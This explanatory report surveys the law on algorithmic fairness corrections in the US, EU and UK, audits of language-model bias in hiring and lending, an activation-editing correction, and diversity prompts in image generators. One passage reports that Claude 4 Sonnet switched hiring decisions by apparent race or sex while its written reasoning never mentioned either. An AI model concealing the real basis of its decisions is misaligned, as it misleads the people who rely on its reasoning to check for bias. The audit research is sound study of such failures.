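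The National Law Review concludes that the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot, meaning a court no longer has a live dispute to decide. Almost all of what the equal protection claims challenged is gone. xAI could still challenge the new notices and documents as compelled speech, but these requirements seem easier to defend than the old disclosures because a company no longer has to explain how it manages the risk of discrimination. Federal officials have been slow to adjust. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's July proposal on pre-emption still named the repealed Colorado law.

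As of 16 November, xAI had neither amended nor dropped its suit, and the court had not ruled on it. The only docket entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal in October. The next step depends on the state's rules for the new law, which the attorney general must adopt before 1 January. The rules were still in draft on 26 October. That day, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have too little time to prepare. Weiser's office has said it will focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise is not binding. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the law and, if necessary, to amend its complaint. If Colorado adopts the rules on 31 December, the deadline will be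 28 January 2027.

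## How European and British law treats the same corrections

The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law would push companies to discriminate to even out their results. If the correction techniques are themselves discriminatory, they should conflict with any ban on discrimination. European law bans much the same conduct as American law, with direct and indirect discrimination roughly corresponding to disparate treatment and disparate impact. But in 2023 a Dutch authority told a company that helping dark-skinned users whom its algorithm had disadvantaged would not be preferential treatment.

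### The Breeze decision

Breeze is a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. It has no chat function, so two people who like each other's profiles go straight to arranging a date, for which Breeze charges them. Each user sees only a handful of profiles a day, so the matching algorithm largely decides whom they can meet, whereas users of other apps can keep rejecting suggestions until they find someone they like.

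The algorithm learns from profile texts and past likes, and it favours profiles that are likely to produce a match. It doesn't receive users' photos, and Breeze doesn't ask about ethnicity. But some users complained in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity, and the company's check suggested that the app showed dark-skinned users less often. Breeze thought this happened because most of its users were light-skinned and many people prefer partners of their own ethnicity, so dark-skinned users probably matched less often and the algorithm then showed them to fewer people.

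Breeze reported its suspicion to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are advisory. It asked whether it was allowed to adjust the algorithm to promote diversity, and how much it could raise dark-skinned users' chances.

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that the Institute started from the Dutch Equal Treatment Act, which covers access to services. An app that works worse for one group gives that group less access. Users may choose dates by ethnicity, but the company may not amplify their preferences. The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity, but it did find indirect discrimination, for which Breeze had offered no justification. The company therefore had to remove the effect. On the second question, the Institute answered that removing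 it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one, so the strict rules on preferential treatment didn't apply.

The decision is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because the Institute accepted Breeze's account without statistics and never decided whether the original algorithm was illegal. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have justified the algorithm by showing that it produced more matches and that no less harmful method was available. The Institute also left unclear whether an app may reproduce its users' preferences without amplifying them. If users liked dark-skinned people's profiles half as often as other profiles, an app that showed those profiles a quarter as often would amplify the preference, but the decision doesn't settle whether it could show them half as often.

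In February 2025 the Institute applied similar reasoning to a much larger company, Meta. It ruled that Facebook in the Netherlands had mainly shown women advertisements for "typically female professions", and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this, as Dotto reported for CNN.

### Encouraging a group and preferring it

If Breeze had gone further and given dark-skinned users an advantage, it would have needed to rely on positive action, the European term for measures that redress a group's disadvantage. These range from targeted advertising to quotas. EU law allows member states to permit positive action but generally doesn't require it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considers it an exception to equal treatment and has set its limits mostly in cases about jobs for women.

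The first was *Kalanke*, decided in October 1995. Two Bremen city gardening employees, Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann, were finalists for a manager's post in the parks department. Management wanted Kalanke, but the staff committee objected, and Glissmann got priority (Brems, 1995, *Case Law*). Bremen's rule favoured women over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. The Court accepted measures that help women compete on an equal footing, but held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went too far because it replaced equal opportunity with equal representation (judgment reproduced by Lexploria).

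Two years later the Court upheld a similar rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). This German state also preferred women over equally qualified men, but it made an exception where reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The Court upheld the rule because this exception, known as a saving clause, obliged the employer to consider each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) the Court rejected a Swedish policy that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

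*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a preference can be lawful only as a proportionate tie-breaker with a saving clause. The Court has been more willing to allow outreach and training, which help people compete without determining the outcome.

*Test-Achats* (2011) concerned insurance rather than jobs. EU law had let insurers charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. A Belgian consumer association challenged this exemption, and the Court struck it down. Insurers had been using sex as a stand-in for factors such as life expectancy and driving behaviour, which vary greatly among women and among men. The case matters for corrections because developers sometimes defend using group membership by saying it makes a score more accurate, and that defence is unreliable in Europe. Weerts and colleagues think that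 raising or lowering a score directly because of a protected characteristic would almost certainly be unlawful without a causal link to the outcome, even if it improved accuracy. They are more optimistic about a medical model that uses sex to interpret symptoms of heart disease, which can differ between women and men, because this need not make anyone worse off.

### The British rules

Britain's Equality Act 2010 divides positive action between two sections. Section 158 covers encouragement. An organisation may act if it reasonably thinks that people who share a protected characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected to it, have different needs or are underrepresented in an activity. The action must be a proportionate way to address that problem. An employer could, for example, offer mentoring to Black applicants under this section or advertise engineering jobs where more women will see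 them.

Section 159 governs the choice of whom to recruit or promote. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other, the preference is proportionate, and the employer has no policy of favouring the group. The last condition is stricter than *Marschall*, where the Court allowed the German state's general policy because of the exception.

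An employment tribunal applied section 159 in 2019, after Cheshire Police rejected Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man. The force had treated all 127 candidates who passed its interview as equally qualified and then given priority to under-represented groups. The tribunal didn't accept that so many candidates were equally qualified, and Furlong won.

Official guidance on algorithms is less definite. In 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory body on AI, warned that some techniques for reducing bias risk introducing positive discrimination, which the Equality Act forbids. It asked the government to explain which techniques are lawful. The data protection regulator suggests in its AI guidance changing the training data, the learning process or the finished model when old data reflects discrimination. But it doesn't enforce the Act, so a developer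 who followed the suggestion could still lose a discrimination case.

### A separate pass mark in Europe

In the example of 1,000 applicants, separate pass marks moved 60 places from group A to group B. If the scores measure ability properly, the separate marks fail under EU law as the Swedish policy did, because people in B get places ahead of better-qualified people in A. They also resemble the Bremen rule, because the software applies the preference automatically. They would fail under section 159 too, because the applicants are not equally qualified and a separate pass mark written into software is a policy of favouring B.

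The firm could use a much narrower rule, suggested by Weerts and colleagues, that treats two candidates as equal if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05, and prefers the under-represented group within that band. A woman with 0.90 could then be chosen over a man with 0.92. Somebody with real power to choose the man would still have to review each case, and the firm would have to show that women were under-represented. It isn't clear that a court would accept a band that wide. British employers would have the further problem that an automatic tie-break also looks like a policy, so a manager would probably have to choose case by case.

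The conflict over separate thresholds therefore also arises outside the United States. Weerts and colleagues argue that it extends to any method that forces equal selection rates, or equalised odds, when the groups' true rates differ. Such a method must treat some people with the same prospects differently, which produces what they call "hidden" quotas, even if nobody sets separate thresholds.

Like Kim in the American debate, however, they argue that many corrections aren't preferences, because calling them that assumes the uncorrected model was neutral. In their view, a developer who removes the effect of managers' prejudice, or improves accuracy for a group the model serves badly, is preventing discrimination rather than taking positive action. This is hard to prove, because hiring records don't show why the rates differ. A firm that simply equalises them may overcorrect and give a preference.

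American and European law differ most on these less direct corrections. The Office of Legal Counsel regards a government's neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, whereas the Dutch Institute told Breeze that it had to make such a change. EU legislation expressly bans indirect discrimination and permits positive action, so a European developer doesn't face the American argument that the duty to avoid unequal results is itself unconstitutional. But the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a fairness correction to an algorithm, so this advantage rests mainly on an advisory decision and on scholars' reading of older cases.

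### Corrections that need forbidden data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), creates an obstacle to these corrections by generally prohibiting organisations from processing data on race, ethnic origin, health and several other sensitive subjects. A company usually needs such data to find out whether its model disadvantages a group, and reweighting and separate thresholds can't work without it. Breeze therefore couldn't easily measure the disparity it had a duty to remove. A year after the decision, a speaker from the company was still describing its efforts to audit the algorithm without breaking privacy law, according to PyData Amsterdam's *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* (2024).

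The GDPR makes an exception for explicit consent, but some users will refuse to state their ethnicity, and those who agree may not be typical. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze could instead reduce popularity bias, the tendency of recommendation systems to show popular items even more than their popularity warrants. For example, the app could guarantee every active user a minimum number of appearances. This requires no data on ethnicity, but without that data Breeze couldn't tell directly whether it had solved the problem.

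Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act would also have allowed developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the EU deleted it days before it was due to apply. It wouldn't have covered Breeze anyway, because dating apps aren't on the high-risk list.

The replacement, Article 4a, comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It keeps the permission for developers of high-risk systems and extends it to businesses that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. For this wider group, the suspected bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The conditions are demanding:

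- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse, applies up-to-date security and controls who has access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, raised the standard to "strictly necessary", as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. In January, the EU's data protection bodies had asked for the strict test, the National Law Review reports.

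Breeze could now plausibly rely on Article 4a for an audit, although it would first have to explain why a remedy that ignores ethnicity wasn't enough. The article suits corrections made during training much better than separate thresholds. A firm with two pass marks needs to know the group of every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with having to delete the data once the bias is gone. Permission to use the data also doesn't make the resulting preference lawful.

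The article is also optional for most businesses. It creates no duty to look for bias outside high-risk systems, and the same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, moving them from August 2026 to December 2027.

Britain already has a comparable permission in its Data Protection Act 2018, which lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equal treatment, but not to make decisions about particular individuals. An employer could rely on this to audit a hiring model, but not to apply a different pass mark to a named applicant.

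### Equalising by making a group worse off

Privacy and positive action law restrict how a developer may help a group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that many corrections close a gap partly by making the better-served group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down.

Their main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first reclassifies some borderline Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more of their cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains but reclassifying more Black patients would reduce accuracy too much, the developer can still close the gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low. The two groups' rates of missed cancers then match, but more white patients have undetected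 cancer and no Black patient is better off.

Developers rarely intend this. Fairness software usually looks for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality rule, and changing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits narrowed gaps by raising one group's figures and lowering the other's. The usual reports give only the size of the gap, so they don't show that one group's figures fell. The researchers concede that these results don't show whether the losses were avoidable.

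Whether a correction counts as levelling down depends partly on whether the benefit is scarce. When the firm moves places from A to B, A's loss isn't levelling down, because B gains what A loses. The same may be true of scans in a clinic with too few scanners, but if the clinic has enough, cutting A's scans is levelling down because B gains nothing from it.

American courts have often tolerated levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider EU law more complicated, because it aims at real improvements for disadvantaged people as well as equal treatment. The cancer example would be hard to defend under EU law. A white patient whom the developer reclassified because of race could allege direct discrimination, and positive action would be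 a poor defence for a measure that helps nobody. In Britain, section 158 would also be a poor defence, because it requires a proportionate way of reducing a disadvantage.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. A clinic might require the model to catch at least 85% of cancers in each group, which gives the developer no reason to worsen anyone's result. In a test on income data, they raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to the men's level without lowering the men's, although this reduced accuracy more than the usual method did.

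But they did it by adjusting the cut-off separately for each group, the technique most suspect under European law. A clinic that lowered the cut-off for Black patients would have a good defence if it could show that the score understates their risk, since the lower cut-off would then correct an error. If the score were equally accurate for both groups, the clinic would have to defend the lower cut-off as positive action.

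## Whether corrected models favour the other group in hiring and lending

Like the defence of the clinic's lower cut-off, the dispute over hiring and lending models depends on a question of fact. People who call corrections discrimination often say that they overshoot, leaving a model that was biased against women or Black applicants biased against men or white applicants instead. Defenders reply that corrections only remove the original bias. Researchers have tested language models for bias in both directions, and the results vary with the model, the task and even the question asked.

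### How an audit works

Economists developed the method to test human employers. They send applications that are identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex, and count the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

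With a language model, researchers can show both versions of an application to the same decision-maker. Suppose a model reads 1,000 pairs of résumés and decides whom to interview. If it accepts only the white version in 30 pairs, only the Black version in 50, and gives both versions the same answer in the rest, the gap is 2 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. In some audits, the applications state race or sex outright, which is a stronger signal than a name but less realistic.

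This method detects disparate treatment but not disparate impact, because real groups of applicants don't have identical records. In the example of 1,000 applicants, a model could ignore names completely and still select people from B at half the rate of people from A.

A gap in scores also doesn't show whether the model raised one group or lowered the other, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés without names. Some models scored certain résumés lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, and others scored them higher.

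### Hiring audits that disagree

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can match résumés to job advertisements. Keita and colleagues report that these models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. An and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned names to about 361,000 résumés and had a GPT model score them from 0 to 100. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, so an audit of race alone or sex alone would have missed part of the pattern.

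Other audits have found that models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that Rozado (2025) tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all preferred female candidates. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) studied applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and sex, with a modest advantage for women.

Some of this disagreement comes from testing different models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same task, using about 6,000 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates with Black or white names. Each model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. These are six of the results, in percentage points:

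| Model | Released | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

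The oldest model had a gap about as large as the one among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear racial gap, although two of the nine results were weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models were tested.

Most of these gaps are too small to fail the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B advanced 42% of candidates, so its 3-point gap leaves the white rate at about 93% of the Black rate. Claude 3 Haiku is an exception, because it advanced only a quarter of candidates and its 5.8-point gap leaves the men's rate at about 79% of the women's.

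Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* when they made the task more realistic. They used real IT résumés and added a company's name, location and published description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had treated the groups almost equally in a simpler test then chose Black and female candidates for interviews more often, by up to 12 percentage points. Every gap favoured these candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's company description caused the gaps, but the gaps remained when they deleted it.

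The newest audit found a different pattern because it tested pay. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 1% and 2.8%. But the wording also differed by sex, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's. The researchers then retested four models with the same wording for both sexes. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of them when the models were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were prompted to act as a senior expert.

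GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both audits, advanced women more often in the interview test and estimated higher pay for men in the salary test. An employer that used it for both tasks could therefore disadvantage men in interview decisions and women in pay, and a correction based on only one test might worsen the bias found in the other.

### Whether safety training caused the reversal

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that every sex bias it detected in six models favoured women and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. It hypothesises that teaching models to avoid bias against women and minorities might also have taught them to favour those groups. This would have happened during post-training, when developers take a model already trained to predict text and train it to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and avoid harmful behaviour.

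The comparison by Gao and colleagues fits the hypothesis but can't establish it. Successive models differ in their data, size and design as well as in their safety training, and only one of the 14 dates from before 2024. That one, an original ChatGPT model, didn't favour Black or female candidates even though it had already been trained on human feedback, so such training doesn't always produce that preference.

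A better test compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten such pairs as part of an audit of 29 models and 177 occupations. The models chose between two candidates whose résumés stated their sex, race and disability status. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often.

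In the matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%. These percentages are large partly because both advantages were close to zero in the base models. The base models also gave little weight to qualifications, which suggests that they were choosing almost at random. Post-training multiplied the weights on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5 and the weights on being female or Black by about five, so the demographic advantages grew by roughly 10% to 50% relative to qualifications. The base models already slightly favoured women and Black candidates, so on average post-training enlarged an existing preference rather than overcorrecting a bias against them.

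*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten other pairs and signalled race and sex only through names. Post-training raised Black applicants' chances by about 1.5 percentage points on average, but the average shift was close to zero when two models were excluded. Of those two, Google's Gemma 3 went from a 7.1-point bias against Black applicants to almost none, and IBM's Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against them to 1 point in their favour, which is roughly what defenders of correction hope for. The average shift toward women was about 1.1 points, or 0.5 without one outlier.

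The two studies may differ because a stated race is harder for a model to overlook than a name, or because they mostly tested different models. Both found that some groups did worse after post-training. Bone and colleagues found that it lowered older applicants' chances by 3.6 points on average, with a decline in eight of the ten models. For disability, Wang and colleagues point to the safety data for Olmo 3, whose training data is public. In that safety data, examples arguing for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% rarer than those about sex and 40% rarer than those about race.

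Post-training can also change one kind of stereotype without removing another. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed a model through three stages of post-training and examined its stories about workers whose sex the prompt didn't specify. After the last stage, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were about three times as high as in the base model, but its stereotypes about which jobs women do remained.

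These comparisons are good evidence that post-training as a whole changes how models treat groups. They don't isolate the effect of safety training, because post-training also teaches a model to read instructions and compare résumés. A developer could isolate it by training two copies of one base model identically, except that only one is trained on the fairness examples. If only that copy favoured women and Black applicants, those examples would be the cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot* recommends a similar comparison, or a check on whether the preference for women holds for engineers as well as nurses.

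### Lending, where the gaps run the other way

Mortgage audits have mostly found that language models disadvantage minority borrowers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) varied the stated race and credit score on real loan applications and asked models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate for Black applicants was 8.5 percentage points lower than for otherwise identical white applicants at an average credit score, and 13.3 points lower at a low score.

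The researchers first calculated that a Black applicant would need a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Their August 2025 revision, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, puts the figure at 52 points. It reports similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and when race could be inferred from names or cities. Greater risk doesn't explain the difference, since Black and white borrowers in the researchers' loan data fell behind on payments at similar rates.

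Human lenders appear to do better than these models. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper on American lenders, found that the racial gap in denial rates was only 1 to 2 percentage points after accounting for the risks the researchers could observe. Risks they couldn't observe explained at least part of that gap.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 8,373 real applications, each in two versions, without stating any applicant's race. One version described the actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the other described a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

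One of those three was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the strongest preference for Black names in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because a model may associate a neighbourhood with property values as well as with traits of the applicant. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a model has one general bias that its developer either corrects or overcorrects.

### Telling a model to be fair

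The simplest correction is a sentence in the prompt. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the racial gap in loan approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell by 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. The instruction didn't make the model favour Black applicants, so a correction can remove a bias without reversing it.

Similar instructions were much less reliable in the neighbourhood audit. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, for the three models with clear gaps:

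| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood's make-up | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 |

A milder instruction, to be fair and obey credit law, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. It also affected the reasons the models gave for denials, which Agarwal and colleagues compared in 60 combinations of model, state and racial group. The models chose "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 combinations without an instruction and in 35 with the mild one. A rejected borrower can't dispute or fix a reason like "Other", and US credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons.

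The set-up may partly explain these failures. The prompts left out credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a different prompt format from the one the models were trained on, which could have weakened the fairness instructions in particular.

Formatting is a less likely explanation for the results of Karvonen and Marks, who tested leading commercial models as well as open ones. Every prompt included one of four fairness instructions, one of which forbade "positive discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups". The instructions worked in the bare test, but when the prompt described a real company, Mistral Small 24B's average gap in favour of Black candidates across the four instructions rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

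Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. For example, it accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same one under the name Todd Baker, citing plausible strengths and weaknesses each time.

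An employer therefore can't rely on an instruction that passed a simple test, because adding its own job description or company text might bring the gap back. The employer would have to test the exact prompt it uses, and test again after changing it.

### Removing race and sex from a model's activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried a correction that doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. They changed its activations instead. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these internal numbers, so that text about men tends to lie further one way and text about women further the other. The edit works as follows:

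1. The researchers run the model on invented cases that differ in race or sex, and average the activations for each group at every layer of the network.
2. They subtract one group's average from the other's. They divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, so that a few large numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole to a length of one. This gives the direction.
3. They find where each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint.
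4. When the model reads a real résumé, the software moves its activations to the midpoint along the race and sex directions, and leaves everything else unchanged.

For each direction, the last step is:

new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If men's cases average 4 along the sex direction and women's average −2, the midpoint is 1. The correction moves both a résumé at 3 and one at −1 to 1, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them.

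The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, which has mostly Black students, or Emory University, which doesn't. Removing names from résumés wouldn't have hidden that clue.

General performance fell slightly in most models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 percentage points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Acceptance rates hardly changed in the bare test, but in the realistic one Gemma-3 12B's rose from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's rise. Closing even a 12-point racial gap by raising white candidates' rate would add only 6 points to the average, so the edit probably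 also made the model more likely to accept candidates of any race. An employer would have to recheck its pass mark after such an edit.

The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers could apply it to open models but not to GPT-4o or Claude. Only those models' developers could edit them this way.

#### Whether the edit treats anyone by race

No court appears to have ruled on an edit like this. The argument for its legality is that, unlike a system with a separate threshold for each group, the software applies one formula to every applicant and never receives race as an input. Two applicants who differ only in name should get nearly the same result. The researchers used group labels only on invented cases. Someone who loses an interview because of the edit has lost an advantage that the model gave them for their race or sex, and nobody is entitled to that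 advantage. In these tests that person would usually be Black or female, so people who oppose group-aware corrections have little reason to object.

A challenger could reply that the adjustment depends on how strongly a résumé suggests race. The software moves a résumé that mentions Morehouse one way and one that mentions Emory the other, which might count as altering test results by race under the 1991 ban. This argument seems strained when the adjustment only stops race from affecting the result, but it is stronger if the direction also carries information relevant to the job. For example, an edit that made a model disregard an applicant's work running a society for women engineers would deny her credit for real experience.

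The edit also differs from blind-at-decision training in that it doesn't try to equalise selection rates, so it should leave in place a gap that comes from qualifications. The legal risk would rise if a developer adjusted the edit until the groups' results matched, because the Office of Legal Counsel objects to governments pursuing that aim.

### From simulations to employers' decisions

These audits used prompts written by researchers, and real employers may use the models quite differently. A recruiter may review the model's choices, or a vendor may have trained the model further on its own data. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of the candidates, which no employer with hundreds of applicants could do. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from a single field and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, since they can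 suggest income and education.

The audits also cannot show whether a model chose the better worker, because the candidates are invented and have no job performance to measure. The models tested are ageing quickly. The newest one in any of these hiring audits came out in April 2026, and results can change a lot between releases, as they did between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.4-mini.

Small gaps could still matter if many employers relied on similar models. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of their ten models would probably have rejected that person in favour of a rival. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%, mainly because post-training made the models agree more about qualifications. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The calculation assumes that employers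 follow the model's choice. The applicants suing Workday would need evidence of what its software recommended and what its customers then did, and none of these audits examined either.

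## Image generators that added diversity where it was false

Image generators draw imaginary people, so their bias lies in whom they draw when the user hasn't specified, whereas a biased hiring model can deny a real applicant an interview. Early generators relied heavily on stereotypes, and developers responded by making them vary the people they drew. In February 2024 one such correction led Google's Gemini chatbot to draw Black and Asian people as Nazi soldiers.

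### The stereotypes that came first

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) compared images from Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, with US labour statistics. The researchers generated 100 images for each of ten occupations, using prompts such as "a photo of the face of a software developer". The model depicted 99% of software developers as white, although only 56% of American software developers identified as white. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants it depicted looked female.

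The model's errors followed the prestige of the job rather than simply exaggerating real majorities. American cooks are more often white than American chefs, who earn nearly twice as much, but the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white.

Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP, the component that Stable Diffusion uses to connect words with pictures, to sort the faces into only three racial categories. The percentages are therefore rough, but sorting errors probably can't explain a gap of 43 percentage points. Rewording the prompt helped only sometimes. Adding "from diverse cultures" made the software developers in the images more varied, but when the researchers asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had dark skin.

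Newer generators err in different directions. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and compared 100 images per prompt with US census data. All three drew software developers in fairly realistic proportions. Across all the prompts, though, matching the census would require changing the race of about 31% of the people drawn by Google's Imagen 4 Fast and 45% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5. Imagen drew too many white people, and too few Black people whenever they made up more than 5% of the real group. Stable Diffusion drew too few white people and too many Asian chief executives and actors.

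Prompts that mention no job or place produce even less variety. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two leading commercial generators for "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases. Face-analysis software classified 96% of the 3,200 people in the images as white. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71% of the time. The software classified none of the 1,600 people from Google's model as Black, almost two years after critics accused Google of refusing to draw white people. Balestri used the developer interface, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

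Image generators may exaggerate sex imbalances in jobs less than they used to. *BAFIS* (2026) found that all but one of the generators it tested drew a smaller share of men in technical jobs than German employment statistics show. In a small test in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew men in 69% of images across five jobs, compared with 85% for older open models.

### How a system adds variety

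A developer can try to balance the training pictures, but changes to training data can have side effects. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that when the company filtered the data for its DALL-E 2 generator, the filter itself created or amplified demographic bias, which OpenAI then had to correct. Changing the prompt is cheaper and requires no retraining:

1. The user types "a firefighter".
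2. The system checks whether the prompt specifies a race or gender.
3. If it doesn't, the system adds a demographic word, which varies from one request to the next, or has a language model write a longer description that includes the word "diverse".
4. The generator draws the altered prompt, which the user may never see.

OpenAI introduced a correction of this kind to DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, the system added words such as "African", "Asian" or "Latin". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the technique applied to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender. In the company's tests, users became 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI said it wanted to reflect the world's population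 more accurately, but the test measured only whether users noticed variety, not whether the images matched the population's real proportions.

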